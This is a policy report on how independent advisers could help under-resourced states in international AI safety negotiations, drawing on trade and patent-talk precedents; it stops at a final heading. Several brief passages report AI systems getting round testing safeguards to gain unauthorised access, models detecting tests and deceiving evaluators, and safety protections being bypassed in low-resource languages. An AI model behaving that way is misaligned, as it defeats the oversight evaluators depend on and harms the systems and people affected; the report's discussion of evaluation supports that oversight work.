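# Independent technical advisers for states negotiating AI safety agreements

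## The current talks on AI safety and who takes part

Independent technical advisers help governments in international negotiations on subjects that few diplomats know well. They read drafts, explain what a technical term would oblige a state to do and suggest better wording, on behalf of the government that asked them rather than the meeting as a whole. Developing countries have relied on such advisers in trade and intellectual property talks for decades. Talks on artificial intelligence (AI) now raise a similar need, because a few companies in a couple of countries build the most capable systems, while almost every government has to deal with the effects.

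A delegation is the group of people who speak and negotiate for one state. Large states can send lawyers and engineers backed by a government laboratory. An under-resourced delegation has too few people, or too little legal or technical knowledge, to follow and influence all the talks that affect its state. The talks aim to produce AI safety agreements, meaning any texts in which states commit themselves on the testing, oversight or limits of advanced AI. These include binding treaties, which create legal duties for the states that ratify them, and political declarations, which record what leaders say they intend to do. Ignoring a declaration may damage a state's reputation but does not break the law.

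A few technical terms recur in nearly every text. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might, for example, give a model access to a copy of a company's computer network and record whether it breaks in without human help. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which agreed duties begin to apply. If states had agreed to treat unaided break-ins as a threshold, a developer whose model broke in during that test could have to warn governments or hold back the release. A model that fails with one hour and no tools may succeed with two days and good tools, so a threshold is of little use until the parties also agree on how to measure it.

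### The United Nations Dialogue

By December 2026, states were discussing AI safety in several forums. None of the forums or declarations described below places a binding duty on any state.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership because every UN member can take part. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025, in the same resolution that set up a scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the two bodies. The idea came from an expert group that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023. According to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans*, the group saw that cooperation on AI was growing while countries of the Global South (broadly, the developing countries) remained outside it, and recommended a recurring policy forum informed by a panel of scientists.

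Delegations met for the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the work on safety there. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, 2026) puts attendance at 170 countries. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before (allAfrica, 2026, from the UN's news service). If both numbers are right, about two in three delegations were newcomers.

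They were newcomers to the Dialogue, which the United Nations says neither regulates nor enforces. Research ICT Africa says its influence lies in setting the agenda, since delegations can agree on principles and shared expectations, and consensus may lead to UN resolutions. It also warns that African states will keep negotiating one at a time with larger blocs unless they arrive with a joint position. The next session is due in New York in 2027, and Bogantes Zamora and Finlay expect it in May. Before then, they want the UN to draw up a common safety baseline from existing texts and open a trust fund so that poorer governments can afford to attend.

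### Two calls from groups of leaders

Smaller groups of governments have moved faster. On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal after several AI systems had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The signatories of the appeal, which appeared as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), make three requests:

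1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also see to it that states in every region can draw on scientific knowledge and on "trusted evaluation".
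3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The leaders want pre-release testing to be "mandatory," but only a national law or a later agreement could make it so. Their request for a new institution is weaker, since they ask UN members only to "explore" it.

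Trusted evaluation is probably the most important promise for an under-resourced delegation. Some governments have an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models. A government without one has to accept results from the developer, a foreign institute or a private tester. The call does not specify which of these would count as trusted, or by whom. It also does not specify who would pay, or whether a state could request a test of its choice, in its own language and on its own systems.

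At its launch, the call was backed by 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The launch list included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Germany and Canada. It did not include the United States or China, where the leading developers work, or any of the least developed countries, which the UN lists as the poorest and most economically vulnerable.

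France followed with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November at a summit President Emmanuel Macron hosted. The list of signatories has grown quickly, and most published counts are out of date. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies on the first day, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, including Sierra Leone, a least developed country. Macron told the Bridgetown summit on 23 November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, allAfrica reported.

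The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to holding everyone in the AI industry accountable according to their role, and to sharing information about serious incidents. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. If the repository is created, it could directly help states that cannot run their own tests.

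The text's commitments vary in strength. In one passage, all signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". In the passage on developers, companies promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which could let them decline many tests. The text sets no deadlines or capability thresholds. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks*). Macron argued at Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the principles before they gain access to markets. If governments required this, the voluntary declaration would gain commercial force.

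Government copies of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ in wording. The Canadian copy records a consensus on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch copy and the Élysée's add "verification". Verification means checking whether promises have been kept, so a government considering endorsing the text would want to know which version it was joining.

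### Bridgetown and the proposed framework

Barbados and the United Nations held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. Global Issues reported, from a UN briefing, that the expected participants included ministers from Norway and Finland, industry leaders, heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. More than 250 representatives took part, according to a Chinese news agency report, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). The organisers left military uses of AI off the agenda and planned no negotiated outcome. Participants issued a Call to Action urging governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and proposed shared regional computing power.

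Guterres has asked UN members to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica reports that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply these measures.

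Three days earlier, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital and emerging technologies, had said of the plan, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," according to Global Issues. He said countries could use the framework to build up their own national arrangements for AI safety. This is hard to reconcile with the request for independent, credible oversight, because overseers usually need a right to inspect the companies they oversee, and a voluntary framework gives them none. National laws might supply that right, developers might grant access by agreement, or the oversight might consist of published reports. A delegation would need to find out early which of these the drafters have in mind, but it may not get a quick answer, since Guterres leaves office at the end of December and a successor will inherit the proposal.

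In an address to the Security Council the next day, 24 November, Guterres repeated his call for negotiations on a legally binding text on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). For frontier models, however, he asked for common baselines, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and the voluntary framework.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

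The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, also hold talks with each other. They held a round on AI in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

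In their separate accounts, the White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, quotes both and explains that President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "SI" for the same technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, though the Chinese text does not contain it. Neither quoted passage defines an incident, so it is unclear whether the channel would be used if a model broke into a bank in a third country. Other states do not take part in these talks, but what the two governments agree on incidents or testing is still likely to shape what they will accept at the UN.

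### Secretariat, panel and advisory body

A government that cannot judge a draft by itself might turn to the UN staff who run the talks or to the scientists who report to them, though both can offer only limited help.

A secretariat is the permanent staff of an international organisation or process, and member states expect it to be neutral among them. According to Research ICT Africa, four parts of the UN system jointly staff the Dialogue's secretariat: the telecommunications agency ITU, the education and culture agency UNESCO, Gill's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the Secretary-General's own office. The staff organise the sessions and the follow-up. They can tell a delegation how the process works and which earlier text a phrase comes from, but because they work for all the member states, they cannot help Kenya win an argument against Germany.

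The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 after an open call. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Its main product is a yearly report that synthesises existing research on the non-military opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The UN describes this work as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and says the panel represents no country or group of countries.

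An advisory body works for the states it advises. In trade, for example, lawyers at the Advisory Centre on WTO Law in Geneva help individual developing countries with their own positions in the World Trade Organization, including in disputes against other members.

Remarks by Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, in Bridgetown show why a panel cannot do the adviser's job. As allAfrica reported, Mottley wants governments that buy access to a model to be able to cut it off in an emergency, and wants a developer to pay if its AI agent hacks a Barbadian bank. The Paris Call comes close to both demands but fully meets neither. In it, developers promise mechanisms to shut down operations "within their control", which leaves control of the shutdown with the developer rather than the government. Policy makers recognise that laws must clarify who is responsible for "large-scale damages", but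 one hacked bank could be a national emergency for a small island without counting as large-scale elsewhere.

A small state in that position might have to decide whether to endorse the current text or hold out for a buyer's switch. Scientists can report whether such a switch would work, but the decision also depends on how much the government would give up to get it, whether its neighbours would join the demand, and what it would settle for if the developers refused. The panel has no mandate to weigh those things for one state, and if it did so for Barbados, it would owe the same service to the governments on the other side. It also gives its assessments to all member states at the same time. That is a good way to share evidence, but it would ruin negotiating advice, because a fallback position is useless once the other delegations have read it.

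Guterres told the Security Council that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives all of them the same evidence. Shared evidence removes some of the main disadvantage of smaller states, but larger states can add the views of their own institutes and lawyers. The evidence also does not yet reach negotiators in an orderly way. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay complain that scientists and diplomats work separately, with no structured way to talk to one another.

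The UN's own staff also cannot easily fill the gap. Gill's office helps run the Dialogue, and Gill coordinates the panel's secretariat and presents the Secretary-General's framework to the press. The United Nations states that the secretariat does not direct the panel's science and that no UN office reviews the findings. Even so, a delegation with doubts about the framework could hardly ask Gill's office for the best case against it.

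## What an under-resourced delegation lacks

When a small state gains little from a negotiation, its diplomats tend to blame a lack of capacity. "Capacity" covers several problems that need different remedies. More travel funding doesn't help a delegation that has no instructions from its government, and a good lawyer is of little use if nobody was free to attend the meeting where the clause changed.

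Suppose a draft AI safety agreement says that developers "shall carry out appropriate evaluations" before releasing a frontier model. A delegation can fail to deal with that clause in at least five separate ways.

| What is short | How it shows | What an adviser can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| People to attend | Two other groups meet at the same hour, and nobody is in the room | Read the documents and help choose which meetings matter, but not fill the chair, unless the government puts the adviser on its delegation |
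| Legal drafting skill | Nobody notices that "appropriate" lets the developer pick the tests | Supply nearly all of it, often within a day |
| Technical knowledge | The delegate cannot say which tests would be worth requiring | Supply most of it, though officials still need to know which AI systems their own banks and hospitals use |
| Independent evidence | The developer reports that the model passed, and the government cannot check | Supply it only with access to the model and a team able to test it |
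| Bargaining weight | The delegation offers better wording and the large states ignore it | Point out allies and leverage the state already has, but add none |

Evidence is the difficult gap for an advisory body to fill. Good drafting needs a lawyer and some time, but testing a model requires access from its developer.

Advisers cannot supply a national position either. *Strengthening Developing Countries' Capacity for Trade Negotiations* (2004), a paper from the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up in Geneva, puts clear national policy ahead of everything else. Where ministries have not settled what they want, negotiators fall back on personal views. The paper quotes Vinod Rege, a trade expert, on delegates from some developing countries who boasted that they had largely made their government's policy themselves. An adviser in that situation may end up making the policy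 instead, which is little better.

### What trade delegations in Geneva asked for

The WTO began work in 1995 with a much wider agenda than its predecessor, GATT, which had dealt with trade in goods. Talks now also covered services and intellectual property, and developing countries became parties to several older agreements that they had previously chosen not to join. In December 1996, mainly under pressure from large developed countries, ministers added investment, competition policy, government procurement and trade facilitation (getting goods through customs faster).

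According to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Negotiating at the World Trade Organization*, many ambassadors had no expertise in most of these areas. They also didn't get detailed briefs from home, where the responsible officials often lacked the expertise too. Many took positions under a "veil of uncertainty", unable to tell whether they were protecting their country's interests. Training alone had not solved this. GATT's secretariat had run three-month courses for officials and, from 1973, seminars, but its staff were neutral and kept to the facts and the views of each side.

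A group of Commonwealth ambassadors asked for their own adviser, based in Geneva and senior enough to deal with them directly. The Commonwealth Secretariat appointed Rege, a former WTO director, who started in August 1997 on a six-month trial. Rege drafted background papers with officials from the missions, who then discussed them with their ambassadors. A delegation could also ask in confidence for a paper or legal opinion that no one else would see. This help took about a fifth of Rege's time, and members said they could not get it elsewhere. A consultant who interviewed members in 2002 found that most of them highly valued having an expert available at short notice.

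This diagnosis comes partly from Rege, who was hired to address the problem and whose 1999 article is the source of the phrase about the veil. But the ambassadors had asked for drafting and technical help before Rege was appointed. They did not ask for more staff, although they had few.

The South Centre counted those staff from the WTO's directory of April 2002. Developing countries averaged 3.81 delegates in Geneva, and developed countries 5.82. The gap looks modest partly because the developed group includes former communist states with two delegates each. The United States had 16 and Japan 22. The average for developing countries includes 23 members, most of them least developed countries, that had no mission in Geneva and so count as zero. Without them, the average is nearly five. Many of the small missions also had to cover the United Nations and every other organisation in the city.

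The larger difference was in the support delegates had. Developed countries could rely on specialists at home and fly them in, while many missions from developing countries had to do their own technical analysis. When an experienced official left, the replacement often had to learn trade law on the job. By September 2004 the WTO also classed 21 members, all developing countries, as inactive because they owed at least three years of dues. The secretariat stopped mailing documents to members that far behind, though they could still download them.

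In a body that decides by consensus, a country that missed the early discussions has a formal right to object later, but the South Centre found that such countries struggle to use it. The UN's talks on AI also rely heavily on consensus, and the early discussions are happening now.

### Whose priorities the help served

Developing countries did get help, but many resented its terms. The South Centre complained that much of the assistance was "donor-driven", meaning that the governments and institutions that paid for it also decided what the recipients needed. Delegates told its staff that the WTO secretariat's programmes focused on how to comply with existing rules and taught a narrow reading of the exceptions for developing countries. Others objected that the programmes prepared them to discuss new subjects that developed countries wanted on the agenda and they did not. The South Centre competes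 with the providers it criticises and wrote the paper for the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, so this is an advocate's account. The Commonwealth project is nevertheless a documented case of the problem.

Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom paid for Rege's work through a special fund. In August 2003 *The Guardian* reported that donors were unhappy with the papers on the four new subjects because the papers did not support their efforts to open negotiations on those subjects. The donors had wanted to read the papers before Rege finished them. In the settlement that followed, they dropped that demand and received two of the five seats on the committee overseeing the adviser. The committee would review how Rege spent the time but would not vet the papers.

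That was a decent outcome for the recipients, but for a while it was unclear whether the project would survive. An AI adviser will eventually face the same conflict, most likely over a clause that costs a donor's own companies money.

CUTS International's *Trade-related Technical Assistance to Developing Countries for WTO Negotiations* (2020) gives a more recent account. CUTS is a non-profit group that supports trade negotiators, and a former delegate from a developing country wrote the study with Swedish funding. In the early years, donors often required recipients to spend the money on firms from the donor country, and some negotiators recalled this happening as late as the mid-2000s. Recipients have since gained more say in how projects are designed.

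By 2020 delegations could get help from many providers, including the WTO itself, several UN bodies, donor governments, think tanks and a growing number of consultancy firms, many of which need not publish their results. Yet delegations were receiving the same legal analysis, training and logistical support year after year. The study gives three likely reasons: the agenda keeps changing, trained staff move on, and missions keep poor records of what they have learned. It also raises the possibility that some governments have grown used to being helped.

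The study's best example of support that may have changed an outcome is the group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states, which had received help from the European Union and Britain since 2006. The group's proposal became the basis of the section on developing countries in the WTO's agreement on trade facilitation. The timing is consistent with the support having helped, but the evidence is thin. Nobody had measured what the group could do beforehand, and much of the other evidence consists of private conversations and compliments from the WTO's director-general at the group's own meetings. The study calls its own evaluation broad-brush. An advisory body for AI could easily avoid this weakness by recording what each delegation can already do before giving any advice.

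### Does a bigger delegation get more of what it wants?

Climate negotiations provide the best evidence on delegation size, because the UN publishes lists of participants for each annual summit, or COP. Klöck, Baatz and Wendler (2025), in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*, used the lists for the eight summits from 2015 to 2023. They judged that a state needs about 15 people to attend the relevant meetings, follow some side events, talk to the press and get some sleep. On average over the period, 31 parties fell short of that number. More than half of all parties, 105 in total, sent 15 or fewer people at least once.

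There is a clear case for a minimum delegation size. One observer at the 2014 climate summit counted at least 17 meetings going on at once, and the final session in 2019 overran by more than 40 hours. The researchers admit that the case for setting the minimum at 15 is weaker. In an earlier survey of negotiators from small island states, about three quarters said their country should send between four and ten people. Headcounts also include security staff, campaigners and sometimes oil company employees. Rwanda listed 11 delegates in 2017 and 191 in 2023, but its negotiating skill almost certainly didn't grow at that rate. In a companion piece to *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*, the researchers add that at the 2024 summit, the host Azerbaijan registered 1,130 people and Nicaragua registered two.

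None of this measures influence, which Weiler (2012) tried to measure in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*. Weiler used delegates' interviews and recorded statements to place each state's position on eight issues, such as targets for cutting emissions, then calculated how far each position lay from the Cancún Agreements of 2010, giving more weight to the issues a state cared about most. A state counted as more successful the closer the agreements were to its position.

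States with larger economies and states more vulnerable to climate change did better, while those with extreme positions or a large share of emissions did worse. Cooperative tactics, such as proposing compromises, helped states on the issues that mattered most to them. Weiler had also expected "internal power", meaning delegation size and negotiating skill, to help, but the study does not list it among the main determinants.

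That should worry anyone who plans to fix the problem by adding delegates, but it isn't conclusive. Cancún was one stage in a long process, and a state that lost there may have won something elsewhere in return. Some states probably opened with positions they did not hold so they could concede them later. Skill is also much harder to measure than GDP.

The effect of delegation size on success is also hard to isolate, because size depends on other factors. *Which Countries Send More Delegates To Climate Change Conferences* (2020), a study of the summits from 1995 to 2015, links size to a country's resources and its interest in the subject. If large delegations do well, their governments' wealth may explain both their size and their success. Haselip, Bois von Kursk and Bekker-Nielsen Dunbar found that poorer, climate-vulnerable countries sent much larger teams after the Paris summit of 2015,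 and they too treat size as only one factor in success. Klock and Castro (2022) used data from 1995 to 2019 to examine when small delegations instead borrow people from outside government, send more experienced negotiators or keep the same team from year to year.

Timing may matter more than the size of a delegation. Lehigh University describes research by Arias, who argues that scholars overrate powerful states because they study the final vote, when those states can use money or military strength most easily. Early on, when fewer people are watching, such resources are harder to turn into influence. Costa Rica, for example, championed a General Assembly resolution recognising a right to a clean environment, and it passed over opposition from China and other major powers. The resolution was not binding, so the major powers had less reason to fight it. Most AI texts so far are also non-binding,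 which suggests that an adviser will be most useful before there is a full draft.

### The gap in AI

The UN's scientific panel found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no active part in the major discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. The presence of 111 newcomers at the Geneva Dialogue in July is consistent with the first finding. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists 13 of the 55 African Union countries as having a strategy or a draft policy as of July 2025. The 13 include Rwanda and Zambia, both least developed countries, so poverty does not prevent a country from developing one.

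A national AI strategy is not detailed enough to serve as a negotiating brief, and even a bill may lack the detail to make it work. Okolo and Raji found that a Nigerian AI bill requires risk assessment but does not sort risks into levels or include the technical specifications it would need. A delegation will struggle to settle such questions in international negotiations if its own parliament has not settled them.

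Capacity to respond when something goes wrong is even more unequal. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams, the specialists who deal with cyberattacks, and low-income countries have six. Gill gave these figures in November, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, according to Global Issues. There are far more high-income countries, which inflates the contrast, but the low-income group has about 25 members, so at least three quarters of them have no team. If such a government agreed to report serious AI incidents within, say, three days, it might not find out about them in time.

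Gill added that many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere. Song Haitao, a member of the scientific panel, told the Geneva meeting that countries of the Global South generally have gaps in technical assessment, safety audits and standard-setting, Xinhua reported. A firm count of governments that can run their own evaluations is hard to find. Governments with AI safety institutes or similar offices formed an international network in November 2024. Its first members were the European Union and nine countries, of which Kenya was the only one in Africa. Other governments have set up institutes since, but even if the number had tripled, more than 160 UN members would still lack one.

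A state with its own institute is still short of evidence. Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* reports the panel's finding that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel also found that models can detect when they are being tested and may deceive the testers. Rich states have this problem too, but they have more ways to press a company for access.

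Some useful evidence costs less to gather. In November the panel published a brief on building AI capacity. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, reports that people can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Native speakers can build tests for this with ordinary access to the model and no data centre. If a government shows a widely sold model refusing a dangerous request in English but answering it in the national language, it brings evidence to the negotiations that the developer may not have.

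### How different the developing countries are

The label "developing countries" is too broad to show what a delegation lacks. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a July report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) sort these countries into four types by their capability and by what they want from AI rules. They assess capability in five areas: infrastructure such as data centres and electricity; research; investment and industry; skilled people; and institutions able to regulate.

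| Type | Main aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Use AI for economic and social development | Most members of the African Union |
| Rule-balancing | Adapt outside rules on safety and compliance | ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Gain technological and regulatory independence | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |
| External-embedding | Work through regional and global bodies | Pacific island states, Caribbean nations |

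India has engineers and a market that companies want, so it probably needs little from an advisory body beyond the occasional second opinion. A Pacific island state may need help with almost everything, starting with which meetings to attend. The African Union's members are somewhere in between, and Cai and Guan's argument implies that these states may first ask how a safety clause would affect the price of AI services.

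The types are coarse, since most of them describe whole regions. ASEAN includes both Singapore, which has an AI safety institute, and Laos. Barbados is grouped with the countries that work through other people's institutions, yet it co-hosted the Bridgetown summit, where Mottley pressed the country's own demands. Still, the differences are significant enough that Cai and Guan expect only loose cooperation on specific issues, such as affordable computing and data in local languages, rather than a single southern bloc. An adviser to several of these governments should expect them to disagree.

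Cai and Guan conclude that inclusion depends more on "capability provision" than on seats at the table. They mean that countries should be able to evaluate models and regulate what they buy. Their argument suits China, which presents itself as a supplier of AI capacity to developing countries, but the Geneva experience supports it, since most of the ambassadors who asked for an adviser already had seats.

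### A checklist for a foreign ministry

A ministry could work through these questions in an afternoon, ideally with someone from the technology ministry in the room.

1. Has any minister approved what the country wants from an AI safety agreement? If not, settle that before hiring anyone.
2. At the last round of talks, how many meetings did the delegation miss, and did it choose which ones? Missing half by choice may be sensible. Missing them by accident calls for someone to sort the agenda, or for a neighbour willing to share the work.
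3. Give a government lawyer one clause, such as the companies' promise on independent evaluation in the Paris Call. Can the lawyer say by the next day what a company could refuse under it? If not, the shortage is in drafting.
4. Can any official explain how a developer tested a model that the government uses, and name a test that is missing? If not, the delegation needs technical advice, and probably some training.
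5. Does the government hold any test result that did not come from the developer? Is any of it in a language most citizens speak? Two negative answers point to shared testing, since written advice will not fill the gap.
6. Who would lose something if this state refused to sign, and which other states would refuse with it? If the answer to both is nobody, put the effort into a coalition first.
7. Will the people who learn all this still be in post in two years? If that is unlikely, decide now who keeps the files.

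## Negotiating support from the South Centre

A developing country that cannot tell what a draft clause would require of it can ask the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation in Geneva. The Centre belongs by treaty to its member governments, all of them from developing countries, so its staff can openly take their side. Its work on patents is the nearest precedent for AI. Patents were also a technical subject, and the countries whose companies owned the technology had drafted most of the rules before other delegations had studied them.

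### Who owns it and who pays

The Centre grew out of the South Commission, a group of public figures from developing countries led by Julius Nyerere, the former president of Tanzania. An office stayed on after the commission reported in 1990, and a treaty made it a permanent organisation on 31 July 1995. Syam, a senior member of the Centre's staff, tells this history in *Three Decades of Global Engagement*, and the account is favourable to the Centre.

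The South Centre's *Member Countries* page lists 54 states. Its member list updated in July (South Centre, 2026) also names 54 but gives the total as 55. The members include China, India, Brazil, Barbados and about a dozen LDCs. Fifteen members signed the founding treaty in 1994 but have no ratification date listed. Many states with very small delegations are not members. Micronesia is the only Pacific island member, and neither Kenya nor Rwanda belongs. Developing countries that are not members may still be able to ask for help. Gerhardsen (2006) reported for a specialist news service, in *Intergovernmental South Centre Bolsters Its IP Programme*, that the Centre's services were open to the government of any developing country, member or not.

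All members sit on the Council of Representatives, the highest governing body. According to the Graduate Institute (2019), the Council appoints a nine-person board, whose members serve as individuals for three-year terms. Thabo Mbeki, the former president of South Africa, chairs the board. Carlos Correa, an Argentine scholar of patent law, runs the office as executive director. Gerhardsen counted 30 to 35 staff in 2006, four of them working on intellectual property. The Graduate Institute's profile, written under Correa's predecessor, lists 27.

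Members are supposed to pay "assessed voluntary contributions" on a scale the Council adopted in 2005 (South Centre, *Financing*), but nobody can make a country pay. Fewer than 20% of members pay, which means ten countries at most. India, China, South Africa and, from this year, Indonesia pay more than their share. Correa gave these figures to the Council in April, in a report published with the members' statements (South Centre, 2026). The Centre ran a deficit in 2024 and a larger one in 2025, the only two years in the past sixteen when operating income fell short of costs. Correa warned that its reserves might not cover another deficit.

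Almost all the Centre's costs are in Swiss francs, so Correa made a modest request that members pay the 2005 amounts in francs instead of dollars. A country due to pay $55,000 would pay 55,000 francs, which is more because the franc is worth more than the dollar. Barbados told the Council that the Centre's work was critically important, and that officials at home were studying the proposal and would return to it the following year.

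The South Centre's founders had planned to fund its office more reliably, with the interest from an endowment. Gerhardsen reported that the Centre had not managed to build one by 2006, although the Advisory Centre on WTO Law was later funded partly by an endowment. Foundations and development agencies therefore pay for particular projects.

### What a delegation receives

The South Centre's support before the November 2025 meeting of the TRIPS Council, where WTO members discuss the intellectual property agreement, is a good example of the service. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, staff briefed delegates from developing countries on 28 October and gave them a matrix of agenda items and possible outcomes. They recommended positions on most items. On the overdue review of TRIPS, for example, they advised delegates to insist that it examine the agreement's effects on development and health.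 A review limited to national laws might give developed countries material for complaints about non-compliance. Individual delegations could also ask for their own advice.

One item on the list was the Centre's own application to attend the Council as an observer, which the staff encouraged delegates to support. The request is reasonable, since an adviser who cannot attend depends on what delegates remember of the meeting, but the Centre was still using a briefing to ask its clients for a favour.

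The Centre's help is broader in the months before a negotiation. In January 2025, together with an American university programme and Indonesia's mission, it took more than sixty people, fifteen of them ambassadors, to Montreux. They prepared for a year of committee meetings at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that administers most patent and copyright treaties. Such retreats let states with similar views agree on a position before they meet the other side. Before a UN trade conference that October, the Centre's staff gathered comments on the whole draft outcome for the Group of 77 and suggested wording.

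Sisule Musungu, who then led the intellectual property programme, told Gerhardsen that the Centre offers options and evidence, not "policy prescription". However, its advice in October 2025 came close to prescribing positions. Delegates could ignore it, but those without instructions from home will probably read out the positions it recommends.

### TRIPS and the advice that came too late

The TRIPS negotiations show what happens when such help is missing. Watal, then a mid-level official in the Indian delegation whose seniors had moved on to other subjects, describes the talks in *WTO TRIPS Agreement* (2025). When governments launched the trade round in 1986, most developing countries thought its mandate on intellectual property concerned counterfeit goods. By 1988 industry associations in the United States, Europe and Japan had drawn up a legal text very close to the final agreement. India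 began to study the subject seriously only in May 1989, the year the United States put India on a list of countries with weak intellectual property protection.

Developed countries submitted full legal drafts in early 1990. Fourteen developing countries replied in May with a more general paper, which the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, had helped to write. UNCTAD provided nearly all their outside help, and most of it came from one international lawyer. When the discussion became technical and moved into small meetings without records, UNCTAD could do little. Almost all the other technical advice at the talks came from industry. The text was almost final by December.

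India did win ground on compulsory licences, which let a company make a patented product without the owner's consent. Indian patent law allowed them, and the United States wanted to restrict the grounds for them tightly. Watal first tried an alliance with other Commonwealth countries, which collapsed under American pressure. India then proposed to merge two draft articles, one on compulsory licences and one on use by governments, and to put both under the same conditions. The European Union, Canada and Japan liked the idea, which left the United States alone. The proposal came from an official who knew the drafts line by line and had a large generic drug industry at home to defend, not from any organisation.

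The South Centre took no part in those talks. Its first major contribution came afterwards, in 1997, when it published a guide to TRIPS for developing countries. The guide explained that the agreement still allowed compulsory licences, imports of branded medicines sold more cheaply abroad, and delays for poorer members. Lawyers call these the TRIPS flexibilities. A book by Correa followed in 2000, with options for patent laws that would comply with TRIPS and still protect public health.

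### Doha and the deadline for LDCs

In November 2001, WTO ministers meeting in Doha adopted a declaration on TRIPS and public health, which confirmed that each member may grant compulsory licences and choose the grounds for them. Watal, who by then worked in the WTO secretariat and was one of two people facilitating the result, says African countries led the negotiation and Brazil played a crucial part. Years of campaigning by Médecins Sans Frontières and Oxfam on the price of AIDS drugs also mattered. In April 2001 about forty drug companies, under heavy public criticism, dropped a lawsuit against South Africa's medicines law.

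The Centre's share is hard to separate from theirs. Delegates who wanted to show that TRIPS already allowed compulsory licences could find the argument in what the Centre had published before the talks began. Even Syam does not claim that the Centre helped negotiate the declaration, only that it had done preparatory work and then stepped up its work on using the flexibilities. That seems about right. Its most lasting contribution may be training patent examiners to reject weak applications for drug patents. Syam reports that several countries based their examination guidelines on the Centre's.

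LDCs had secured extra time to apply TRIPS from the start of the negotiations, before the Centre existed. Their first deadline was January 2006. The WTO has moved it three times, to 2013, 2021 and 2034, and the agreement obliges the TRIPS Council to grant an extension when an LDC makes a reasoned request. The Centre supported the LDCs' latest request with briefings, public statements and, in March 2021, a policy brief. The LDCs had asked for an exemption that would last as long as a country remained on the UN list and for twelve years after it left, but they got thirteen years for the whole group. The Centre's advice may have helped them make the request, but their legal right to an extension mattered more, and that right did not cover the terms they wanted.

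### Why WIPO's own advice was not enough

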